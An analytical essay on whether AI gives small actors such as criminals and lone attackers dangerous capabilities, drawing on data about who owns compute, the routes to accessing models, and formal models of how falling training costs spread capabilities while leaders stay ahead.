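# Does AI put dangerous capabilities in the hands of small actors? Compute, power and who gets access

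## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that used to need trained specialists, such as finding flaws in software or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Some people could use this work to cause serious harm. Until recently, a group that wanted such work done had to employ specialists, which kept most of it within states and large firms. People who study AI disagree about whether it changes that.

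Some people expect AI to give criminal gangs, cults and lone individuals abilities that once belonged to intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. Others point out that AI runs on expensive chips, large stores of data and a handful of leading models, most of which belong to organisations that were already powerful. They expect AI to leave the gap between strong and weak actors about the same, or to widen it.

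Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one: whether small actors will catch up with large ones, and whether they will get enough capability to do serious harm. A small actor is a person, criminal group, small firm or poor state that cannot train a leading AI model itself. A large compute holder is a company or state that can pay for leading training runs and for very large numbers of model runs.

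### What a model is, and who can use it

The models at issue are very large files of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (Stanley, 2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the stages in which a developer makes one. The developer first collects data, mostly text from the public web. In pre-training, thousands of specialised chips process that text and adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well. Post-training then shapes the model for particular jobs, using worked examples, human ratings or problems whose answers a computer can check. Together, these two stages are called training. Inference is the computation done each time somebody uses the finished model. Compute is the processing power that training and inference use, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres.

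Training a model is a large, one-time expense. Stanley gives the reported cost of training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, as more than $100 million. Inference costs users a small amount each time they run the model, although the amount grows when the model works through long chains of reasoning before answering. A small actor who can't afford training can avoid that expense entirely if somebody else has already paid it.

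A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can stop being one without getting worse. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Anyone can download and run the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but this doesn't give them the chips or data used to train it. According to *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, people discussing openness often overlook how few companies dominate large-scale development.

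Many AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used both to protect and to harm. A program that finds security flaws in software helps both engineers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. The danger depends partly on uplift, which is how much better someone performs a harmful task with AI than with the other means available to them, such as a search engine or a knowledgeable friend. Chan uses the term "malicious uplift" in *AI risks from non-state actors*, and Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, measures it against the actor's baseline skills. The same model can therefore give a novice a great deal of uplift and an expert almost none.

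### The argument in premises

The case against expecting AI to level the field goes like this:

1. Advanced AI capability depends on compute, data and leading models.
2. A few companies and states control most of these.
3. Progress in AI benefits those companies and states too.
4. So scaling AI up does not equalise access to it.

Few people dispute premises 1 and 2, and the next section gives the ownership figures. The government-backed Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) took both as starting assumptions. It listed compute, models and training data as the things AI systems rely on, called their distribution inequitable and said that this concentrates power. The AI Now Institute adds competent staff and users to the list, since users provide both feedback and a market. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how these advantages reinforce one another. Compute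 makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute.

People tend to miss premise 3. When a better algorithm halves the cost of some result, a newcomer may now be able to afford it, but the incumbent gets the same discount on a far larger budget. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, therefore separate two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the largest spenders also move ahead.

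Strictly, the conclusion needs one more assumption, because leaders could gain from progress and still gain less than everyone else. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect this to happen. In their mathematical model, a leader multiplies its investment in compute about 3.6-fold every year while a rival's stays at $1,000. The gap in how well their models predict text opens at first and then closes, because each further increase in compute improves the leader's model less. They are unsure whether this holds once models also learn from synthetic data or by trial and error, rather than only from a fixed body of human writing. That is a serious reservation, since Stanley found developers relying increasingly on such methods in 2025.

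The argument also depends on what "access" means. The premises support the conclusion fairly well if it means access to the best model of the day, but hardly at all if it means access to a particular ability, such as breaking into a hospital's network. An ability that only one company has today may be on sale everywhere in three years, and the company may have something much better by then.

### The promise of "democratising AI"

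The argument is partly a reply to AI companies' long-standing promise to "democratise" the technology. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, found that companies mean at least four things by the word. Democratising use makes AI tools easier for a wide range of people to use, which is what Microsoft meant by taking AI "from the ivory towers". Democratising development lets more people help to design and build the systems. Democratising profits spreads the money, for example through a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratising governance gives the people whom AI affects a say in how others build, share and use it.

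These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI software for discovering drugs. The people who would benefit greatly from it are a fairly small group, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, while a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. If the public decided to restrict such a tool, that would make its governance more democratic but its use less democratic.

Governments have since adopted this vocabulary. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit held in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists "Democratizing AI resources" as one of its seven pillars. In the text reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, that pillar concerns affordable access to AI resources and refers to a voluntary, non-binding charter.

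Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, regards the whole promise as a business agenda with a political name. Rehak argues that companies use it to offer many people the use of AI, while control of large systems cannot spread because building them takes too much capital, labour and organisation. Rehak compares large AI systems to nuclear power because their owners lease access and keep control. On this account, even giving away mid-sized models changes little, since the recipients still lack the other resources needed to make one.

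This is hard to fault as a point about control, but it matters less for the question of harm. Someone who wants to defraud pensioners or break into a company doesn't need to govern the technology or be able to build it. Leased use may be enough, and use is the only kind of access that Rehak agrees is spreading.

### The fear of the lone attacker

The same spread of use worries people who think about weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, revisits a warning the computer scientist Bill Joy gave 25 years ago of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei reasons that mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and that few people have both. Someone skilled enough to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually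 lacks the skill and discipline. If anyone can rent a powerful AI, the loner may get the skill without the long training it normally requires. Amodei concedes that many such people would never finish a project that takes months, but he thinks this offers little protection because a single exception could kill millions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers only modestly more competent. They point out that terrorist groups rarely innovate, because failed experiments waste scarce money and expose members. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Byman and Subrahmanian also expect police and intelligence services to gain from the same technology.

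The disagreement is about how much uplift small actors will get and what they will do with it. Nobody on either side claims that a loner will overtake a state. Amodei worries more about governments and other established actors using AI to seize power than about small groups using it to destroy, so one person can consistently fear small actors and accept premises 1 to 4. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says of concentration and diffusion that "Neither pattern is automatically safe," so it doesn't help to favor one or the other as such.

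### Catching up, and having enough

Relative position is how far a small actor is behind the leaders in capability. The harm threshold is the level of capability at which an actor can cause a given serious harm, regardless of what others can do.

A comparison with cars shows the difference. Suppose a rich man replaces his sports car every year, and over ten years his top speed rises from 200 to 320 kilometres an hour. Over the same ten years, the boy next door trades a moped that does 45 for an old hatchback that does 130. The boy has fallen further behind, from a gap of 155 to a gap of 190. But he can now reach 60, a speed at which a car can easily kill a pedestrian, and his neighbour's faster car doesn't reduce that danger.

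In a race, only the gap would matter. Some uses of AI are like that. Heim and Pilz mention chess and trading, where a slight edge over competitors can bring most of the winnings. It therefore helps to ask whether a feared use of AI is more like the race or the collision.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Toner makes the same distinction for governments, between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". A government that wants to know who is closest to a new breakthrough should watch the frontier, where the cost of the best model keeps rising. The fear that a novice could engineer smallpox in a garage concerns a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper to reach over time. Toner thinks a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

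The leaders' advantage still matters because they can use it to prepare defences. Capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Toner treats this kind of delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Repairing software or stockpiling vaccines raises the threshold an attacker has to reach. Heim and Pilz suggest that large compute holders could use their better models to find vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They doubt this will work in every field, since some, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker.

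### Four routes to a capability

A small actor can train a model, rent one, download one, or copy or steal one. Each route has different requirements, and the argument from ownership applies much more strongly to some routes than to others.

Training a model takes data, expertise and, above all, compute. Small actors, by definition, lack the resources to train frontier models, but this does not rule out every dangerous capability. Heim and Pilz note that some specialised models, such as those that predict how viral proteins interact with a host, may take relatively little compute to train.

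Renting a model requires money and the developer's consent. Chan puts the price of access to frontier models at several hundred dollars, so money is a small obstacle to ordinary use. Consent can be a larger one, because the developer can monitor what customers do, block certain requests, and limit a model to vetted access, which means releasing it only to users whom the developer or a government has approved.

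A small actor can download a model only if somebody with a large budget has already published its weights. The actor then needs enough hardware for inference and some technical skill. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026. Most are far below the frontier, but the harm threshold may be too. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, reports that abilities once confined to frontier systems have spread to models that need little compute, partly because engineers have learned to compress them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models come with "no undo button", because publication is permanent. No developer supervises a model that runs on somebody else's machine.

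Copying a model and stealing one require different resources. The usual way to copy a model is distillation, or training another model on its outputs. This transfers part of the ability at lower cost, but needs plentiful access to the original's answers and a moderate amount of compute. Theft needs a break-in, a disloyal insider or a careless recipient. Seger and colleagues recount that when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, somebody leaked them within a week. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins, summarising an international expert report on AI safety, repeats its warning that theft or leakage could also make closed models available. Whoever steals a frontier model must still run it, and Gundlach and colleagues observe that the largest systems now need several specialised chips working together just for inference.

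## Who owns the chips, the data and the leading models

The premise that a few companies and states control most of what AI needs is easiest to check for chips, because the companies that sell and buy them publish accounts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used those accounts in 2026 to estimate how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them. It counts them in H100-equivalents, named after an AI chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A newer chip rated at 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents.

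Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run the largest fleets of data centres. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), mostly in chips of its own design.

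Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent. This leaves out smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even at the top of that range, China would own about half as much as Google.

### Owning chips and using them

All the hyperscalers except Meta rent out chips. Their customers include two of the most important AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost none of the hardware they use. When Anthropic rents a chip in an Amazon data centre, Epoch AI counts Amazon as the chip's owner and Anthropic as its user.

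The two counts give quite different pictures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later gave an estimate for each of them, covering research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
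|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Itself |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the chips sold were already running, since a chip can take months to get from the factory into a working data centre. If the delay was one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running and the developers used 38 percent of them. If it was two quarters, about 12 million were running and they used 51 percent. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's compute.

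The rest mostly does other work. Google and Meta run enormous systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Cloud customers train smaller models, run open-weight ones, generate images or do biology. Little of this looks like spare capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as saying in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

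Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. This is compatible with the developers' minority share, because it counts computing power by owner, and most of what these three own is available to others or used for other tasks. But it looks somewhat too high even as a figure for owners. On Epoch AI's numbers, the five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world total and Meta owns roughly 10 percent, which leaves Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle with about 61 percent combined, less than two-thirds even with Oracle included. CIO Dive reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 58 percent of hyperscale data-centre capacity, though that covers every kind of computing.

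It makes no difference to a small actor whether the right number is three or five, but it does matter that a company can own many chips without having a leading model, and vice versa. Microsoft and Amazon have vast numbers of chips, yet Epoch AI judges that their in-house laboratories appear much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. OpenAI and Anthropic have leading models and rent nearly all their computing power. Control is therefore still concentrated, but in two overlapping groups that need each other. Chip owners can choose whom to serve, while model developers decide what to build.

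AI developers that rent computing power are using a growing share of the world's supply. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everybody else. They double their share in two and a half years and have about 80 percent within five. The trend continued into late 2026 at least for Anthropic, whose quarterly spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

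Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers' computing power can keep growing fourfold every year. Once they use most of the world's chips, it can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones. Keeping up that pace would then mean more than doubling annual investment, which already approaches $1 trillion.

### Why so few companies own so much

The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. Only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the finest features onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory used in these chips. Nvidia designed the chips that provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

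AI chips are in short supply, which favours the largest buyers. Having few sellers doesn't necessarily limit who can buy, since a handful of companies make nearly all the world's smartphone chips and billions of people own a smartphone. But when a manufacturer can't fill every order, it has good reason to prefer customers who commit well in advance to buying billions of dollars' worth. Nvidia's sales fit this pattern. Its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, as Epoch AI notes from the company's disclosures. The very largest buyers, such as Google and Amazon, can also design chips for their own data centres instead of buying from Nvidia, which makes sense only for a company that will use huge numbers of them. Governments also limit who can buy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October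 2022, which helps to explain China's 5 percent.

A frontier project also needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, so 100,000 of them would cost $3.4 billion, not including the building, network or power connection. Each chip at full load draws about as much electricity as a microwave oven, so the chips alone would need around 100 megawatts, and the whole site perhaps twice that. The buyer would also have to keep buying newer chips to stay at the frontier. The last frontier model trained on a given leading chip typically appears about four years after the chip's release, and by then competitors are using better ones.

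Computation has become far cheaper. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much as the company's 2016 flagship but does seventeen times as much work per dollar. This helps every buyer, but the leading developers have responded by buying much more computation, and anyone who wants to train a frontier model still has to match their spending.

Very few organisations can pay such sums out of income, and even the hyperscalers now struggle. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing by about 70 percent a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by about 23 percent. If those trends continue, spending will exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's spending already does. Chittum reports that the company's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. Once spending exceeds operating cash, companies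 depend on lenders and shareholders to fund their chips.

Lenders favour the same companies. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes an arrangement in which a separate company builds the data centre and borrows the money. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and the lease payments service the debt. The loan is attractive because the tenant will almost certainly still be paying in ten years, which a start-up with eighteen months of funding can't offer. Shareholders are less dependable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its market value in one day in October 2026 after disappointing results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. If investors lose patience, that could slow the process, but it would do little to move the chips to smaller companies.

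The last step completes the cycle in AI Now's account of Big Tech, in which customers' money pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It used the money and the new funding that followed to sign for more capacity with Amazon, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. It also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a competitor with fewer customers. The deal was worth up to $15 billion a year and also covered part of a second site.

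### Data and skilled staff

Data is harder to monopolise than chips, because even a small company can collect the public web text that developers use in pre-training. The large developers' advantage comes after pre-training.

Large developers get some of their data from their users. OpenAI serves around a billion people. When some of them rephrase a question, reject an answer or paste in an error message from the model's code, they show the company where its model fails. A newcomer with 5,000 users gets far less of this information, and almost none about rare problems. Large developers also have an advantage when they buy data. A licence to a newspaper's archive, or a few thousand hours of a doctor's time for writing model answers, costs about the same whether the model has a hundred customers or a hundred million. A large developer can spread that cost over more revenue, as it does with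 the cost of training.

Training environments are the newest kind of data and the one most closely tied to chips. An environment is a practice setting, such as a copy of a software project with a broken function, along with a program that checks whether the model has repaired it. The model tries many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour what worked. Nobody has to write out the right answer, but every attempt uses computation, so a developer with more chips can produce more of this material. Environments for a narrow task may be cheap to build. A group that wants a single skill needs practice material only for that skill, so data is a weaker barrier to one particular dangerous ability than to a general-purpose frontier model, and distillation weakens that barrier further.

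Skilled staff seem to go where the chips are. In 2025 Meta had plenty of computing power but had fallen behind in models, and it tried to catch up by hiring. Epoch AI recounts that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". One company's recruitment drive doesn't establish a general rule, but researchers have good reason to want compute. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments, and comparatively little for final training runs. A researcher who has to wait weeks for chips can test fewer ideas, so an employer without chips has trouble attracting good researchers at any salary.

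Epoch AI found that chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown. The rest, which covers salaries, data and everything else, still comes to billions of dollars at companies of this size. Unlike a data centre, staff can leave and take what they know with them. Meta's hiring campaign relied on this, but a researcher who moves from one giant to another doesn't help small actors.

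Meta's position also shows that compute only loosely determines a company's results. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI and not much more than Meta's laboratory. Within months Anthropic's sales were growing faster than those of any company of its size in history, while Meta was still spending heavily to catch up. Chips are necessary for a leading model, but staff and data are the obvious candidates for what decides who leads among the handful of companies that have enough chips.

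### How much public programmes add

Several governments have responded by paying for computing power that researchers and smaller firms can use. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the main US effort, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives academics and teachers access to chips, data and models, many on loan from companies. NSF counts more than 25 private partners and over 800 research projects so far.

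NAIRR's scale is modest. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports an award of $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme. The award pays for coordination, a web portal and user support. Most of the computing comes from elsewhere, so the award is not the programme's whole budget. NSF announced that one donor, the cloud company Voltage Park, contributed one million hours on H100 chips. That equals about 114 chips running for a year, an amount of work that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done in 34 minutes.

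The European Union has larger plans. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, invites consortia to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres that would sell computing time to European companies, researchers and public bodies. The planned investment is over €30 billion, or $34 billion as converted in Shelton's *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (2026). Governments would provide up to €10 billion of this, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), and private investors would provide the rest.

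Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Not all of that goes into AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. The total comes to about $2 billion a day, enough to match Europe's entire multi-year plan in 17 days.

Much of the European money is also uncertain. *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future, puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The combined €2 billion or so wouldn't pay for even one site, since each would cost €4–5 billion or more. Most of the public money would have to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public contribution as guaranteed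 demand, meaning that governments promise to buy computing time, which makes building less risky for industry.

The plan looks stronger when measured in chips. Four sites would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three would have at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. If each performs like one of Nvidia's recent GB200 chips, which is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the total is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, somewhat less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. But the sites will probably open in the second half of 2028, since they are due within 18 months of a selection planned for early 2027, and the organisers have already had to extend the deadline for some bids. OpenAI expects to have at least five times its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027.

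Public programmes can still give many people enough computing power for a particular purpose, without bringing anyone level with Google. A university group that wants to study how models fail may need a few dozen chips for a month, and access through NAIRR can determine whether the work happens at all. These programmes have little bearing on misuse, because users apply to a public body by name and with a specific project.

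### What anyone can rent

OpenAI and Anthropic did not need to own a data centre to build leading models, which is the best evidence against reading too much into ownership. They did need to pay for cloud computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reported cloud bills for 2025 of $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic.

The same market serves much smaller customers. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, although demand for chips pushed prices up by around 30 percent in early 2026. At $3 an hour, a hundred H100s cost about $50,000 for a week, which many criminal groups could afford. That is plenty of hardware for adapting an open-weight model or training a small specialised one, but nobody will train a rival to OpenAI's best model this way, because OpenAI's bill for 2025 was more than 300,000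 times as large.

Customers can also rent AI compute from firms other than the hyperscalers. The hyperscalers hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute and China holds 5 percent, which leaves roughly a quarter. SpaceXAI has a small part of that. The rest belongs to national laboratories, companies that buy their own chips and, above all, "neoclouds", younger firms that specialise in renting out AI hardware. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, and Epoch AI thinks there are at least dozens more. Some of their growth comes from what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, which made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. These projects are backed by governments outside the United States, but companies own most of them.

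The number of cloud providers makes access to chips harder to control. A customer refused by Amazon or Microsoft can try dozens of others in several countries, and some will vet customers less strictly. Concentrated ownership keeps small actors from training frontier models, since only the largest clouds can supply enough chips at once, but it does much less to keep them from renting a hundred. Whether a hundred chips are enough for anything dangerous depends on how much computation a given capability requires, and that amount has been falling.

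## Why cheaper training spreads capabilities without closing the gap

The price of a given AI result falls because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation. Training a program to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), published in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference, uses a small mathematical model to examine who gains when this happens. Its two main results are the access effect and the performance effect.

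### One curve, two effects

The model starts with a sum of money, i, that somebody spends on training. A function f_h turns the money into a number of operations, and depends on the price of hardware. A second function, f_a, turns the operations into performance, p, and depends on the quality of algorithms. Put together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving a programming problem. Performance rises smoothly with investment, but a capability can appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

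When hardware and algorithms improve, a developer who spends the same as last year gets a better model. This is the performance effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up.

The access effect follows from the same improvement. If $1 million bought performance p last year, it buys more than p now. Because performance rises continuously with spending, some sum below $1 million must now buy exactly p. As long as everyone gets the same improvement and performance can still rise, small actors can't get the access effect without large actors getting the performance effect.

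Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had already worked out both effects for data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. They treated an improvement in data efficiency as multiplying everybody's data by the same factor. One of their examples is the deepfake, a synthetic video of a real person. Deepfake software that needed thousands of hours of footage would do fairly little damage, because few people have been filmed that much. By 2020 one system needed as few as 32 video frames.

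Together, the two effects mean that large compute holders reach dangerous capabilities first and smaller actors reach them later. Heim and Pilz imagine a large compute holder that discovers a dangerous capability X. Later, a smaller company can afford to develop X too, but by then the large compute holder has reached Y, which is more dangerous. The smaller company now has a dangerous capability but is no closer to the frontier.

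### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the pattern matters. Let performance be

p = log10(investment × efficiency)

with investment in dollars. Efficiency starts at 1 and triples every year. The logarithm means that ten times as much money adds one point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a relation of this kind, a straight line between capability and the logarithm of training compute. Suppose a model can help to cause some serious harm once its performance reaches 9.5.

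When efficiency triples each year, every developer's performance rises by log10(3), or about 0.48 points, a year. A developer who spends i dollars therefore crosses the harm threshold after (9.5 − log10 i) ÷ 0.48 years.

| Spending on training | Performance at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | Crosses 9.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9.0 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 1.0 years |
| $10 million | 7.0 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.2 years |
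| $100,000 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 9.4 years |

All three cross the threshold, and the gap between the first and the last stays at 4 points. The cost of crossing falls from $3.2 billion at the start to $13 million after five years and about $54,000 after ten.

Leaders don't usually hold their spending constant. If the largest spender triples its investment every year, it gains 0.95 points a year while the others gain 0.48, so the gap widens by about 0.48 points a year and reaches 6.4 after five years. This can't continue for long, because the leader would have to spend $243 billion on training in year five and $59 trillion in year ten.

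A ceiling on performance would eventually close the gap. If performance can't rise above 10, the largest spender reaches 10 after 2.1 years and stops improving. The $100,000 spender keeps improving and reaches 10 after 10.5 years.

In all three versions, the $100,000 spender crosses the harm threshold after 9.4 years, whether the gap stays the same, grows or disappears. A different rate of efficiency improvement would change that date. The wait would be 15 years if efficiency only doubled each year, and seven and a half if it quadrupled.

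### Where the simple model fails

The basic model assumes that everyone's spending is constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. The first is false, because investment in training rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders. A model in which the gap widens is therefore more realistic, at least while those spenders can keep increasing their investment.

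Improvements don't reach everybody equally either. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of its GPT-2 model in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Advances that companies keep secret spread only when employees change jobs, somebody leaks them or another team makes the same discovery. Companies that design their own chips probably also pay less for computation than their customers do. Unlike extra spending by the leader, this unequal access delays small actors, with the same effect as a lower rate of efficiency growth in the invented example.

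The third assumption also fails, but its failure makes capabilities spread faster. If the $1 billion developer crosses the threshold after one year and publishes its weights that day, everyone who can run the model has the capability immediately, and the $100,000 spender gets it more than eight years sooner. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheaper open-weight models have often replicated the abilities of expensive closed ones within a year. Falling training costs therefore probably explain only part of how fast capabilities spread.

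Performance can reach a technical ceiling, where little improvement is possible, or a practical one, where improvement is no longer useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little left to gain since. A voice assistant that only has to recognise twenty commands gains nothing from learning rare words. Some harmful tasks probably have practical ceilings too, since better writing doesn't help a fraudulent email that is already good enough to fool its recipient.

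A lead can still be valuable when performance is close to its ceiling. Tucker and colleagues point out that other systems can use the output of a very accurate system. For example, a payment system can use face recognition to let customers pay by showing their faces. A slightly less accurate system may be useless for that. The last small improvement may therefore be worth more to a large company than a much bigger improvement is to its smaller competitor.

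In a zero-sum contest, the better model wins however small its advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of lawyers arguing against each other in court and entertainers competing for a fixed amount of attention. Winner-takes-all effects, by contrast, can outlast the technical lead. For example, a company with an early lead may have built its model into an office suite that customers find hard to leave.

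These two qualifications matter more for profits than for most kinds of harm. A fraudster doesn't need the best model to cheat someone who has none. But an attacker facing an active defender is in something closer to a contest. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous abilities may have no fixed level that is enough, including speed in exploiting software flaws and the ability to adapt to defenders.

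### The case that small models catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach and colleagues, predicts that the gap will close, though it starts from almost the same assumptions. In its model too, hardware and algorithms improve for everybody, and the leader's 3.6-fold yearly increase in spending should widen the gap. It reaches the opposite conclusion because it measures performance differently.

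Their measure is loss, the error a language model makes when it predicts text, so lower is better. They take the relation between loss and training compute from earlier experiments:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of training operations, adjusted for better algorithms. The 1.7 is the lowest possible prediction error, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations.

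With these numbers, the leader's advantage peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. It shrinks even though the leader is using more than 300,000 times as much compute as its rival by year ten.

When the advantage peaks depends heavily on the starting point and the exponent. A budget of $1,000 was enough for a leading model in 2017, so the advantage over a developer with that budget should have peaked around 2020. GPT-2 cost $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the advantage over a developer with that much to spend should have peaked in the early to middle 2020s. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the peak comes about ten years after the start instead of about three.

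The argument holds only if loss tracks the abilities people care about, small developers share fully in better hardware and algorithms, and both developers learn from the same fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues themselves question the last assumption.

They also found that the leader stays ahead for longer when a job has several steps that must all succeed. Many attacks on computer networks are jobs of this kind. Suppose one model gets 99 percent of steps right and another 95 percent. They perform similarly on a single step, but on a fifty-step job the first succeeds about 60 percent of the time and the second about 8 percent.

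### Convergence depends on the measure

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, written a year later by the same three people and two co-authors, considerably narrows the *Meek Models* argument. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between developers eventually vanishes even though one developer's compute grows exponentially faster, and "mighty" if some gap persists. The paper proves that every measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate. The plain logarithm in the invented example grows faster than that, so its gap persists unless the measure is given an upper limit.

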